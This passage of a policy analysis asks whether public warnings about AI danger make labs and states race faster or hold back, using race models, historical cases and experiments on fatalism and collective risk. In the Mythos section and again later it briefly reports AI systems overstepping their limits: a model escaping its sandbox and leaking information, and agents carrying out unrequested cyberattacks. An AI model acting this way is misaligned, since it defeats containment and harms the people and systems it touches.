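Emery-Xu and colleagues compared this public information with private information, where each state knows only its own capability. In their main example, public information is riskier when m is above about 6 and safer when it is below. In a less decisive race, cutting corners gains a state little even against an equal rival, so close rivals become careful. Public information also tells weak states that they are weak relative to a particular rival, which discourages them from taking risks to catch up. (Ignorance can be safer still. If states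 don't know even their own capability, the race is never more dangerous than under private information.)

The historical examples given by Emery-Xu and colleagues show both effects. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme a low priority, but he sped it up after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. The United States launched its own satellite four months later. Also in October 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the race might have been prevented by a credible Soviet disclosure, which would have shown that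 the Americans were ahead.

Neither Sputnik nor Khrushchev's boast was a warning about a shared hazard, and the model doesn't cover such warnings either. In the model, states already know how likely a disaster is at each level of safety, and they learn only about capability. Its closest result to news about danger is that states are at least as careful when a disaster would do more harm, whereas a backfire would make them less careful.

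The model helps explain how a warning could affect a race by revealing how capable a lab is. If a leading lab publishes an alarming test result, other labs can compare it with their own results and learn how far behind they are. The same result can also raise enmity, because losing to a rival is worse when the rival's technology is powerful. In the model, higher enmity never makes the states more careful.

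Public evidence can also make the race more decisive by showing which methods work. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb, and it greatly increased its spending.

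Experts disagree about whether rivals should want clarity about each other's progress. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes both views. Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which states cannot tell how far along their rivals are, so a faster and more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage argues that speed itself is the danger because it makes companies and countries cut corners. Karl Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe about AI, so a state could attack because it fears a rival is about to gain a decisive capability, even if that fear is mistaken.

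### When a laggard takes the risk

A state that is behind in a race may keep competing. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that choose whether to deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. In the model, a laggard that is far behind, or only moderately hostile to the leader, doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. A laggard that is very hostile and not far behind cuts corners to gamble for an advantage. If it catches up, the shared risk falls because the laggard no longer needs to gamble.

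For example, suppose a laggard is certain to lose if it waits. If it deploys a system it doesn't fully understand, it has a 25% chance of winning, a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a 55% chance of losing to its rival. With V at 100 and v at 60 in the decision rule, deploying is worth 25 + 33 = 58 and waiting is worth 60, so the laggard waits. If news of a decisive capability raises V to 200 and lowers v to 20, deploying is worth 50 + 11 = 61 and waiting only 20, so the laggard deploys. But if the laggard is so far behind that it has only a 2% chance of winning, with the same risk of catastrophe, deploying is worth 4 + 15.6 = 19.6, and waiting is again slightly better.

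News that a decisive capability is near is most dangerous when it reaches a hostile rival with a real chance of winning the race. A country with no such chance has more to gain by asking for access to the leader's system.

### Calls for a Manhattan Project in 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series "Situational Awareness", published in June 2024, combined a warning with a call to race. He argued that AGI by 2027 was plausible, that superintelligence could soon follow, and that nobody yet knew how to control it reliably. He also argued that superintelligence would give whoever had it first a decisive military advantage, and that American labs protected their secrets so badly that China could steal them. He proposed a large government project to build it, with much tighter security.

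In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar proposal. Its leading recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it.

Both proposals depend mainly on the belief that AGI would be decisive. Aschenbrenner based his forecast on trends in computing power and algorithms, so he could have called for a national project without any evidence that AI was hard to control. The commission's recommendation concerned competition with China, and the fact that it came five months after Aschenbrenner's proposal doesn't show that his led to it. The proposals are good evidence that people who expect a decisive capability soon want to reach it first, but weak evidence that a warning about danger gave them that expectation.

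### Who wanted what after Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, disclosing both a danger and an advance in capability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) described the model as the company's most capable so far, with "a striking leap" in benchmark scores. The company said the model had found thousands of serious flaws in operating systems, web browsers and other software. The model had also escaped from a sandbox, a computer environment meant to contain it, and leaked information to the internet.

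Anthropic did not release the model to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports that about 40 organisations received access.

The Pentagon had barred Anthropic from its contracts and was arguing in court that the company's tools threatened national security, but Axios reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the same department, was using Mythos. Other American officials were negotiating for access within ten days of the model's announcement, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026).

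In June the government also tried to keep the capability from others. An export-control order required Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, and led the company to withdraw two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

Europe mostly asked for access too. Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) quoted "wake-up call" in its headline. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital commissioner, called on Washington to cooperate and wrote that Europe was an economic opportunity, not a security risk, according to News.at's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* (2026). Austria wanted the EU to consider hosting Anthropic, according to Abdullahi's *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*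 (2026). In September, after negotiations, the EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

The European response is consistent with how a laggard with little chance of winning would behave. Austria's proposal would reduce Europe's dependence on the United States by attracting the leading company to Europe rather than competing with it.

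The clearest response in China came from the cybersecurity company 360 Security Technology. On 24 June its founder, Zhou Hongyi, who is also a member of China's top political advisory body, presented a tool for finding software flaws that he called "China's version of Mythos". AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes him saying that such a weapon "cannot be held only by others". *Mutually assured disruption* (Shen, 2026) reports that he compared Mythos to a nuclear weapon and said a Chinese equivalent would deter its use. He also complained that Project Glasswing let American organisations search for China's weaknesses with a model that China could not even look at.

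Zhou took the disclosure as news of a decisive capability and gave it as his reason for building a rival. This is the closest the Mythos case comes to a backfire, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Zhou was selling security products at a security conference, so he had a commercial reason to compare them with Mythos. Only eleven weeks had passed since Anthropic's announcement, so 360 may have started work on the tools before it. 360 said the tools had found 3,432 flaws, of which Chinese authorities had confirmed 105.

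360 also had not trained a more powerful model, but had combined existing models with databases and automated tools. Zhou admitted that Chinese models were still 20% to 30% behind in basic capability, and said that China could not wait for them to catch up before it started looking for flaws. 360's approach resembles that of the laggard that deploys what it has. It could make cyber conflict more dangerous, but it does not show that any Chinese lab developed its next model faster.

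The effect of the warning is also hard to separate from that of the American order, which came twelve days before Zhou's speech. A country that has lost access to a foreign technology has a reason to build its own, whether or not the technology is dangerous. According to Fortune (2026), Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research called the order "a great move for China" because it could help Chinese developers of open models.

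Reactions from before the order are therefore more useful. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* translated several from April. Analysts in China at the consulting firm IDC complained that Glasswing excluded Chinese companies and feared that the gap in security technology would widen. GeekPark, a technology site, published a defence of Anthropic's caution, and a security researcher thought it sensible to let large companies test their defences first. Alarm about falling behind came before the order, but these were commentators, and none of them announced a decision to speed up.

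By August, Chinese officials were worried that Mythos could become an offensive weapon and resented that China could not use it even for ordinary purposes. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*, citing Bloomberg, reported that officials were preparing possible sanctions in case Washington acted first. Mythos also gave them a reason to negotiate, and they wanted a friendly tone at talks on AI before Xi Jinping's planned visit to the United States.

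In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, treats Mythos Preview as proof that AI models are now "tools of global and national strategic consequence". He proposes that outside testers examine powerful models for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and that the government be able to block unsafe ones. He also wants democracies to share advanced chips with one another and deny them to their adversaries, and he compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. An American official who accepted all of this would have good reasons both to test models more carefully and to make sure that China never caught up.

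### Shiro Ishii and al-Qaeda

Two older cases are often cited as warnings that drew people to a weapon. One concerns Shiro Ishii, the army doctor who led Japan's biological weapons programme and its Unit 731. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. According to histories of the unit, Ishii read about the ban and reasoned that a weapon terrible enough for governments to outlaw must be effective.

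The story is plausible, but it comes from later accounts, and there were other causes. Ishii was ambitious, and the army gave him a laboratory in 1932, after the invasion of Manchuria provided a place where he could experiment on prisoners in secret. The Protocol also banned only the use of these weapons, not their development, and Japan did not ratify it until 1970. The ban may have given Ishii the idea, or an argument to use on his superiors, but he did not get a laboratory until seven years later.

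The evidence about al-Qaeda is much better because it comes from one of its leaders at the time. In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote a memo about chemical and biological weapons, which a Wall Street Journal reporter later found on a computer he had bought in Kabul. Zawahiri wrote that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention" to them by repeatedly expressing concern that they were easy to make. Al-Qaeda then set up a small programme and recruited scientists, but it is not known to have produced a usable biological weapon.

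Al-Qaeda had already tried to buy uranium in the early 1990s, so it was interested in weapons of mass destruction before Western warnings drew its attention to a particular kind. This is a clear example of an attention hazard, and the harmful detail was that the weapons were cheap and simple. The leading AI labs already know that advanced AI is worth building, so warnings are more likely to attract governments, investors and companies that had not taken the technology seriously.

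### Whether a product launch would have done the same

If rivals respond to capability, they might respond as strongly to an ordinary product as to a warning. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free chatbot in November 2022 without calling it dangerous. Within weeks Google's managers had declared a "code red", and in February 2023 Google announced its own chatbot. The American government also reacted to a product in the summer of 2026. The Next Web reported that after Moonshot released a system said to rival the best American models, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on developers found to have stolen intellectual property.

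A product can speed up rivals more than a warning does, because they can study its answers, train their own models on them, or have it write their code. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the South China Morning Post that the safeguards in Fable 5 might make it nearly impossible for Chinese developers to use the model in this way. Founder Park, a Chinese site for company founders, made a similar argument in a piece about Mythos that ChinaTalk translated, saying that once the best models are no longer on public sale, trailing labs will struggle even to find out how those models work.

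Anthropic's decision to publicize the danger but withhold the model may have slowed its rivals compared with an ordinary launch, because they learned that the capability existed but had less help in reproducing it. The decision could have sped them up compared with saying nothing, since rivals learn nothing about a model that nobody outside the company has used unless its developer describes it.

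A warning seems to reach people whom a product would not. Companies don't usually advertise that their software can attack other countries' infrastructure, and a minister who ignores a better coding assistant may pay attention to software described as a "cyber nuclear weapon". Zhou's argument for a deterrent depended on that description. The warning may matter more than a product launch to governments and armed forces, but a launch is probably at least as strong a signal to rival labs, which follow every release closely.

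### The charge that warnings are advertising

Some critics think AI companies publicise the danger of their models to sell them. An American official accused Anthropic of "fear tactics" over Mythos and told Axios that the company was successfully using its "cyber weapon" to win friends in government. Founder Park imagined Anthropic telling companies that hostile hackers would soon have the same abilities, then charging for protection. Cyber Zen Heart, a Chinese technology account, thought Anthropic had real safety concerns but was also showing that it could raise prices. Mythos Preview would cost Glasswing members $25 per million input tokens (pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens, which the account said was about 67% more than Anthropic's previous best model.

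A warning can be profitable and still be true. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status* makes this point, and notes that researchers with no company to promote gave similar warnings years before today's leading labs existed. Those earlier warnings support the general claim that AI is dangerous, but they are less useful for judging a company's claims about a particular model, which outsiders may be unable to test.

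A warning is less likely to make rivals race if they believe companies issue warnings to attract customers. Suppose rivals think there is a 20% chance that a company is close to a decisive capability. If they expect the company to issue a warning 90% of the time when it is close and 10% of the time when it is not, a warning raises their estimate to 69%. If they think the wish to attract customers increases that 10% to 60%, a warning raises their estimate only to 27%.

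ChinaTalk found that few Chinese observers loudly doubted Anthropic's claims about Mythos's abilities. One reason may be that outsiders could check some of the evidence. Mythos had found and repaired a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, widely used video software whose code is public. Evidence that others can check makes a warning more useful to people who want to prevent harm, but it also gives rivals better proof of what the model can do.

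A warning that works as advertising can also help the company that issues it develop AI faster. If frightened customers pay more for protection, the company can spend the money on computing power for its next model, even if no rival changes its plans. Anthropic committed $100 million in free use of Mythos to Project Glasswing and planned to charge members after that. It also gave up whatever it could have earned from a public release, so it is unclear whether the warning brought in more money than it cost.

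## Speeding up because restraint seems pointless

A developer may accept that AI is dangerous and still speed up because it thinks slowing down would achieve nothing. People usually call this attitude fatalism, but they use the word for several beliefs that affect a race in different ways.

### Three beliefs that people call fatalism

Someone may believe that the technology is inevitable, that catastrophe is inevitable, or that their own restraint changes nothing. Each belief can be true without the others. For example, superintelligence could be certain to arrive but turn out harmless, or a catastrophe could be likely unless one particular company stops.

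Believing that superintelligence is inevitable does not by itself give a developer a reason to hurry. If someone will build it whatever one company does, neither hurrying nor holding back will change whether it gets built. A developer with this belief speeds up only if it also believes something else, such as that it would be more careful than its rivals.

Under the decision rule, expecting a disaster that no developer can influence brings the gain from racing closer to zero but never makes it positive. After the shared alarm, the gain was −3.4. If the developer also comes to believe that such a disaster has a 50% probability, the value of every outcome halves, so the gain becomes −1.7 and the developer still holds back. At 90%, the gain is −0.34. It reaches zero only at 100%, when the developer has no reason to prefer either course.

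The belief that one's own restraint changes nothing can reverse the decision. The gain fell to −3.4 mainly because the developer thought its own speed added 15 percentage points to the risk. If it thinks its speed adds only 1 point, and nothing else changes, the gain is

0.2 × (70 − 42) − 0.6 × 0.01 × 100 = +5

and the developer races. Whether the warning has backfired depends on what the developer believed earlier. If it put its added risk at 5% before the alarm, its gain was +4.6, so the warning made racing slightly more attractive. If it had always put its added risk at 1%, its gain was 7.6 − 0.6 = +7, and the warning made racing less attractive. A developer that was already fatalistic may race on despite a warning, but the warning backfires only if it makes the developer more fatalistic.

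### How more danger can make the next risk look smaller

Economists have shown that evidence of danger can persuade even someone who reasons correctly that their own risky acts matter less. They call this rational fatalism.

Suppose that each exposure to a danger has a chance q of causing some irreversible harm, and that n exposures will happen whatever you do. One more exposure makes a difference only if all the others turn out to be harmless, which has a probability of (1 − q)^n. It then causes the harm with probability q. The risk it adds is therefore

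q(1 − q)^n

With ten unavoidable exposures, the results are:

| Risk per exposure (q) | Total risk from ten exposures | Risk added by one more |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 0.9 points |
| 9% | 61% | 3.5 points |
| 30% | 97% | 0.8 points |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.05 points |

The added risk is highest when q is 1/(n + 1), or about 9% here. Learning that q is 9% rather than 1% gives someone more reason to be careful, but learning that it is 50% leaves them with almost no reason, because the harm will almost certainly happen anyway. The added risk peaks when q is 33% with two unavoidable exposures, and when q is about 2% with fifty.

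### Experiments on HIV and COVID-19

*Scared Straight or Scared to Death?* (Kerwin, 2022) tested this idea in southern Malawi, where people greatly overestimated how easily HIV spreads. Kerwin chose 70 villages at random and assigned half to receive accurate information. Interviewers surveyed 1,503 adults in 2012 and re-interviewed 1,292 one to four months later. In the treated villages, they explained that a person who regularly has unprotected sex with an infected partner has about a 10% chance of infection in a year. That is roughly 1 in 1,000 per act, although the interviewers gave only the yearly figure. At the second interview, people in the untreated villages put the risk from one such act at 74% on average. The information roughly halved this estimate in the treated villages.

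The experiment made HIV seem less dangerous, so people who were ordinarily cautious would have more sex afterwards, and people who were fatalistic would have less. On average, participants had 11% more. But the 112 people in the tenth with the highest initial estimates of the risk had 49% less. The other nine tenths had about 15% more on average, although the increase was statistically clear in only two of those nine groups.

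About 9% of the participants therefore behaved as fatalists, and the rest reacted in the ordinary way or hardly at all. If bad news has the opposite effect of good news, a frightening message would make most people more careful and a small group more reckless.

This is good evidence that rational fatalism exists, but Kerwin could not assign people's initial beliefs at random, so the 112 may have differed from the others in ways that the analysis missed. The study also relied on participants' own reports of their behaviour. Fatalism appeared only among people who put the risk of a single act with a random partner above about 80%, whereas the theory predicts it at 22% for someone with four exposures. People may need to feel almost certain of harm before they give up on caution.

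Jesper Akesson and four colleagues found a similar effect early in the COVID-19 pandemic. In their online experiment with 3,610 people in the United States and Britain, one group saw high expert estimates of how infectious the virus was, another saw low estimates, and a control group saw neither. The more infectious people thought the virus was, the less willing they were to keep their distance from others, which is closer to a warning that backfires. But as Kerwin points out, the experiment did not find the predicted difference between people with high and low initial beliefs. It also measured only an average effect on what people said they would do, so it cannot show how many became fatalistic and how many became more careful.

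### Whether the same reasoning applies to AI developers

The people in Malawi enjoyed the benefits of sex whether or not they later became ill, whereas a developer would lose most of its prize in a catastrophe. This makes a large difference in the decision rule. Suppose racing amounts to one more exposure, on top of n training runs by others that will happen anyway. The chance of surviving those other runs, (1 − q)^n, then multiplies both the benefit of racing and the danger it adds:

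(1 − q)^n × [0.2 × (100 − 60) − 0.6 × q × 100]

The part in square brackets is positive only if q is below about 13%, however many other runs there are. With ten other runs, the gain is −0.43 when q is 20% and −0.02 when q is 50%. As the danger rises, the decision matters less, but racing never becomes the better choice.

Fatalism can change the decision if racing brings rewards that the developer enjoys before any catastrophe, such as revenue, salaries and fame. Suppose these are worth 0.3. The gain is then −0.13 when q is 20% and +0.28 when q is 50%, so this developer would refuse to race towards a dangerous technology but would race towards a much more dangerous one. Rational fatalism is therefore more likely in people who care about the next two years than in people who care about the long-term prize.

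The small number of leading developers also weakens the case for fatalism. Suppose three labs each plan four risky training runs, and one lab considers cancelling its four.

| Risk per run | Total risk if all three race | Total risk if one lab stops | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11.4% | 7.7% | 3.6 points |
| 10% | 71.8% | 57.0% | 14.8 points |
| 30% | 98.6% | 94.2% | 4.4 points |
| 50% | 99.98% | 99.6% | 0.4 points |

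At a risk of 10% per run, one lab can reduce the total risk by almost 15 percentage points by stopping, which is hard to dismiss. At 50%, one lab stopping alone reduces the total by almost nothing, but the three labs could still remove the entire risk by stopping together. A lab that thinks its own restraint is pointless therefore has even more reason to want an agreement.

The table leaves out any effect that a lab's restraint has on its rivals. In Gan's model, where rivals respond, one lab's restraint cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 57%. The head of a leading lab is probably wrong to say that slowing down would change nothing. That argument is stronger for a junior engineer, a small investor or a company far behind the leaders.

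Doubt about the size of the danger is another reason for restraint. Suppose a developer thinks the risk of catastrophe per run is equally likely to be 1% or 50%, and expects ten runs by others. One more run then adds about 0.5 percentage points to the total risk on average, ten times as much as if the developer were sure of 50%. Almost all of that increase comes from the 1% case, because the world then has a good chance of surviving the other ten runs, and an extra run could cause a catastrophe that would not have happened otherwise.

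The comparison with HIV also breaks down because a person can be infected without knowing it, but a developer can usually tell that its past models have not caused a catastrophe. A copy of a model running somewhere without human knowledge might be an exception. A developer would therefore have to be fatalistic mainly about its rivals' future runs. Kerwin's results suggest that unavoidable future exposures can be enough to make people fatalistic, since participants who thought they might already have HIV did not respond significantly differently from those who thought they did not have it. But rivals' future runs are unavoidable only if the rivals cannot agree to stop them.

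### What AI developers have said

Developers often describe AI as inevitable, but they seldom say that their own actions make no difference. When Elon Musk launched xAI in July 2023, he said that AGI seemed certain to happen, so the choice was to "either be a spectator or a participant", according to Fortune (2023). He gave influence as his reason for joining the race, adding that a spectator can't do much to affect the outcome. Anthropic's "calculated bet" would likewise make no sense if it didn't matter who developed AI.

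Musk came closer to accepting a catastrophe when he launched Grok 4 in July 2025. Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, reported that he thought AI would most likely be good, but had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it wouldn't be, because he would at least like to be alive to see it. Someone who felt this way would count a catastrophe as slightly less bad. If this raised the value of a catastrophe from 0 to 20 in the decision rule, the gain from racing after the alarm would rise from −3.4 to −1.6. A catastrophe would have to be worth about 38, more than a third as much as winning safely, before this attitude alone made racing worthwhile. A remark at a product launch is also weak evidence of how Musk makes decisions.

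The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, have made the fullest case that full automation is inevitable. In *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), they argue that inventions appear soon after they become possible, whoever makes them. For example, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day, 14 February 1876. The founders conclude that the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to begin it.

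The telephone shows how little one inventor's restraint can achieve, because Gray could have supplied it if Bell had not. But it doesn't show what would happen if every inventor held back. Barnett and colleagues accept that bans and barriers can delay a technology, and delay is what pacing is meant to achieve. To argue for speed, they also need the separate claim that automation would bring abundance and longer lives, so people should want it soon. A reader who expected automation to end in disaster could agree that it was inevitable and still want to delay it as long as possible.

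In *Technocalvinism*, Drago replies that people can still choose the order in which they develop technologies. For instance, they could develop defences before the dangerous technologies that make them necessary.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, changed his position on slowing down AI in 2026. In January, he called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing it "fundamentally untenable" in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that if one company didn't build it, others would nearly as fast, and that if all companies in democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. He thought democracies could gain a little time by denying those countries advanced chips.

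By September, Amodei wanted to slow the pace at which models improve. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that this was necessary because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody asked for. He still thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could have learned little about controlling powerful AI from the weak models of the time. He wrote that today's models are an "almost endless gold mine of insight", so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

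In this case, alarming evidence made a developer less fatalistic. The incident showed Amodei that AI was dangerous, but also that the models were now advanced enough that extra research time would be useful. He remained cautious about acting alone. Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators access to its work, but the shared limits on speed that he proposed depended on other companies and on governments.

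The "Pacing the Frontier" statement, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reproduced in full, describes the same difficulty. It warns that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to coordinate a slowdown. Its signatories doubted that restraint by one developer would work, but wanted governments to make joint restraint possible.

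In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin, a former US Treasury official, sees "a collective fatalism in the industry", the belief that somebody will sooner or later invent whatever is possible. Martin concludes that an indefinite pause is impractical but that slowing AI a little could leave time to make it safer. Even if Martin is right about the industry's mood, believing that a technology will eventually be invented is compatible with slowing its development.

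No well-known survey has asked staff at the leading labs whether they think their own restraint would matter. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues did survey 2,778 researchers who had published at major AI conferences. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad was between 5% and 10%, depending on the wording of the question. That is far below the near-certainty at which people in Malawi became fatalistic. But most of these researchers did not work at leading labs, and they answered well before the incidents of 2026.

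### When hopelessness slows people down

People who expect a catastrophe may also lose interest in projects whose benefits take years to arrive. Kerwin cites research by Victoria Baranov and Hans-Peter Kohler, who found that when HIV became less deadly in Malawi, people saved more and invested more in skills and education. Greater fear of an early death presumably has the opposite effect.

The decision rule gives the same result if racing has an upfront cost. The developer that thinks its own speed adds only 1 point of risk sees a gain of +5 from racing. If racing costs 4 upfront, the gain falls to +1 and it still races. If it then comes to believe there is a 50% chance of a disaster that nobody can prevent, the benefit halves but the cost does not, so the gain becomes 2.5 − 4 = −1.5 and it stops. Expecting such a disaster therefore encourages projects that bring returns quickly, such as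 releasing a finished model, and discourages slow ones, such as building data centres.

There is little sign so far that hopelessness has reduced investment in AI. Martin notes that AI stocks fell in the week after company leaders called for a slowdown, but investors who expected slower growth would have sold their shares even if they did not fear a catastrophe.

Hopelessness can also lead researchers to quit, and several resigned with public warnings in 2026. Under the formula Tadepalli uses for software progress, a lab that lost a tenth of its research labour would progress about 6% more slowly. But the people who leave are likely to be among the most worried, so losing them could also make the lab less careful. Others may stay because they think leaving would change nothing, which is the same reasoning that keeps a company in the race.

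People who march for an AI slowdown may be very frightened of AI, but they presumably believe that restraint could still work, since protest usually needs some hope. Discussing a march called Stop the AI Race, the novelist Robin Sloan argues for slowing down to make sense of existing AI models, which could keep businesses and researchers busy for decades even if development stopped immediately.

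## When shared danger has restrained rivals, in experiments and in history

Researchers can pay people to play small games in which only the level of danger changes, and see how many hold back. Such games are useful because nobody can rerun the AI race itself with a different level of danger.

### A race in which the danger is private

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people recruited online and told each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who had gone further won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split it.

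Unsafe development put only the player who chose it at risk. A player who won or tied after choosing it in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance, depending on the group, of losing everything earned in the race. Choosing it in half the rounds halved that risk, and a player who lost the race faced none.

From the second round on, the 338 participants in the main analysis chose unsafe development 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before the experiment that players would be safer at 90% than at 60%, but they were not. The 10% group played less safely than the other two, but the difference was only just significant. This comparison is also less reliable because the researchers added the 10% group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group.

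The players may have responded weakly to the danger because a little unsafe play was worth the risk at every level. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays safe. A player who does the same gets 9 units from the rounds and half the prize, for a total of 59. A player who plays unsafe just once wins by half a step. Even in the 90% group, that player has only a 10% risk of losing everything, and so can expect about 99 units. In the 10% group the figure is about 109. Raising the maximum risk ninefold therefore reduced the expected gain from one unsafe round only from about 50 units to about 40.

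Players responded more clearly to each other. The table gives results from the fullest version of the analysis, a logistic regression in which a coefficient of 0.69 would mean the odds of unsafe play double.

| What might predict unsafe play | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| The rival played unsafe in the previous round | 0.607 | 0.002 |
| The player is one step further ahead | −0.296 | 0.048 |
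| The player's own first choice was unsafe | 0.217 | about 0.06 |
| Maximum risk of 60% instead of 10% | −0.132 | not significant |
| Maximum risk of 90% instead of 10% | −0.191 | not significant |

A player who had just played safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to unsafe development if the rival had played unsafe. Being one step further behind raised the odds by about a third, but only when both players had played safe in the previous round. After playing unsafe, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to do so again than those who were behind. The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is therefore weaker than the paper's title suggests.

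These findings about rivals and race position are all exploratory, because Fernández Domingos and Han looked for them after their original predictions had failed. Some pairs may also have contained two reckless people, which would make each player seem to copy the other. When the analysis allows for differences between pairs, the coefficient for the rival's last move falls to 0.282, which could be due to chance (p = 0.057).

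If AI developers behave like these players, their response to a warning will depend mostly on what they see their rivals do about it. But the players had only a few pounds at stake, and nobody's recklessness could hurt anyone else, so testing whether a shared hazard restrains people requires a different kind of game.

### Games in which everyone loses together

Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced such a game in 2008, in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. As *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes it, groups of six played ten rounds, and each player started with €40. In each round, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left. Otherwise, they all had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing it.

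| Chance of losing everything if the group fails | Expected money left if nobody gives | Money left if everyone gives a fair share | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

The middle columns explain much of the result. At 10%, the groups were right to let the fund fail, because prevention cost more than the danger it removed. At 50%, the two were equal. The case for cooperating was strong only at 90%, and even then half the groups fell slightly short. More danger did produce more restraint here, as it should when everyone shares the loss and can help prevent it.

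The players in that game knew exactly how much they had to give. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested what happens when players don't know this. In the experiment, 400 students at the University of Magdeburg played in 40 groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten cheap poker chips, at €0.10 each, and ten expensive ones, at €1 each. Every chip contributed earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group contributed fewer chips than a threshold number, each member lost €15.

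When the students knew that the threshold was 150 chips, eight of ten groups reached it. So did all ten groups that knew the threshold but were told only that the loss would be between €10 and €20. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, all 20 groups suffered the catastrophe. Sixteen of them had contributed so little that it was certain, and the other four had still faced a risk of at least 80%.

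The difference comes from what one person's contribution can achieve. With a known threshold of 150, a student whose nine partners have given 135 chips can prevent a €15 loss by giving 15 chips, which cost €6. With an unknown threshold, once the group has given 100 chips, each further chip up to 200 lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. The student who gives that chip gains €0.15 from the lower risk and the €0.05 that every chip earns, but the chip costs €1. The group as a whole gains €2. Knowing the threshold therefore makes the game a trust dilemma, while uncertainty about it turns the game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

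With a known threshold, 98% of the students gave at least as much as they had pledged. With an unknown threshold, groups proposed a higher target of about 166 chips but contributed about 78. Even with a known threshold, two groups failed, each because one member gave far less than promised.

In a follow-up experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg tried narrower ranges for the threshold. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports that no group avoided catastrophe when the threshold lay between 140 and 160 chips, but four in ten groups avoided it when the threshold lay between 145 and 155.

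Hurlstone and colleagues then ran the closest thing to an experiment on a public warning, in which 240 people played a version of Milinski's game in groups of six. Most groups knew at first only that the threshold was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of these groups received an unexpected message that narrowed the range.

| What the group knew | Average contribution | Groups that gave at least $120 |
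|---|---|---|
| Threshold is $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 30% |
| Range narrowed to $84 to $156 | $109 | 40% |
| Range narrowed to $108 to $132 | $124 | 70% |

The precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game, and the vague one did not. The rise in successful groups from 30% to 70% could still be due to chance, since there were only ten groups of each kind. Even after the precise warning, only two of the ten groups gave the $132 that would have made them completely safe, although it would have cost each player $22 out of $40.

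Players learned from these warnings where the danger began, whereas people learn from most AI warnings that the danger is real or larger than they thought. Barrett and Dannenberg's results suggest that people can cooperate even if they disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be, but struggle to if they disagree about how far they can safely go. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can pace each other along a safety line, but they have the advantage of knowing where it is.

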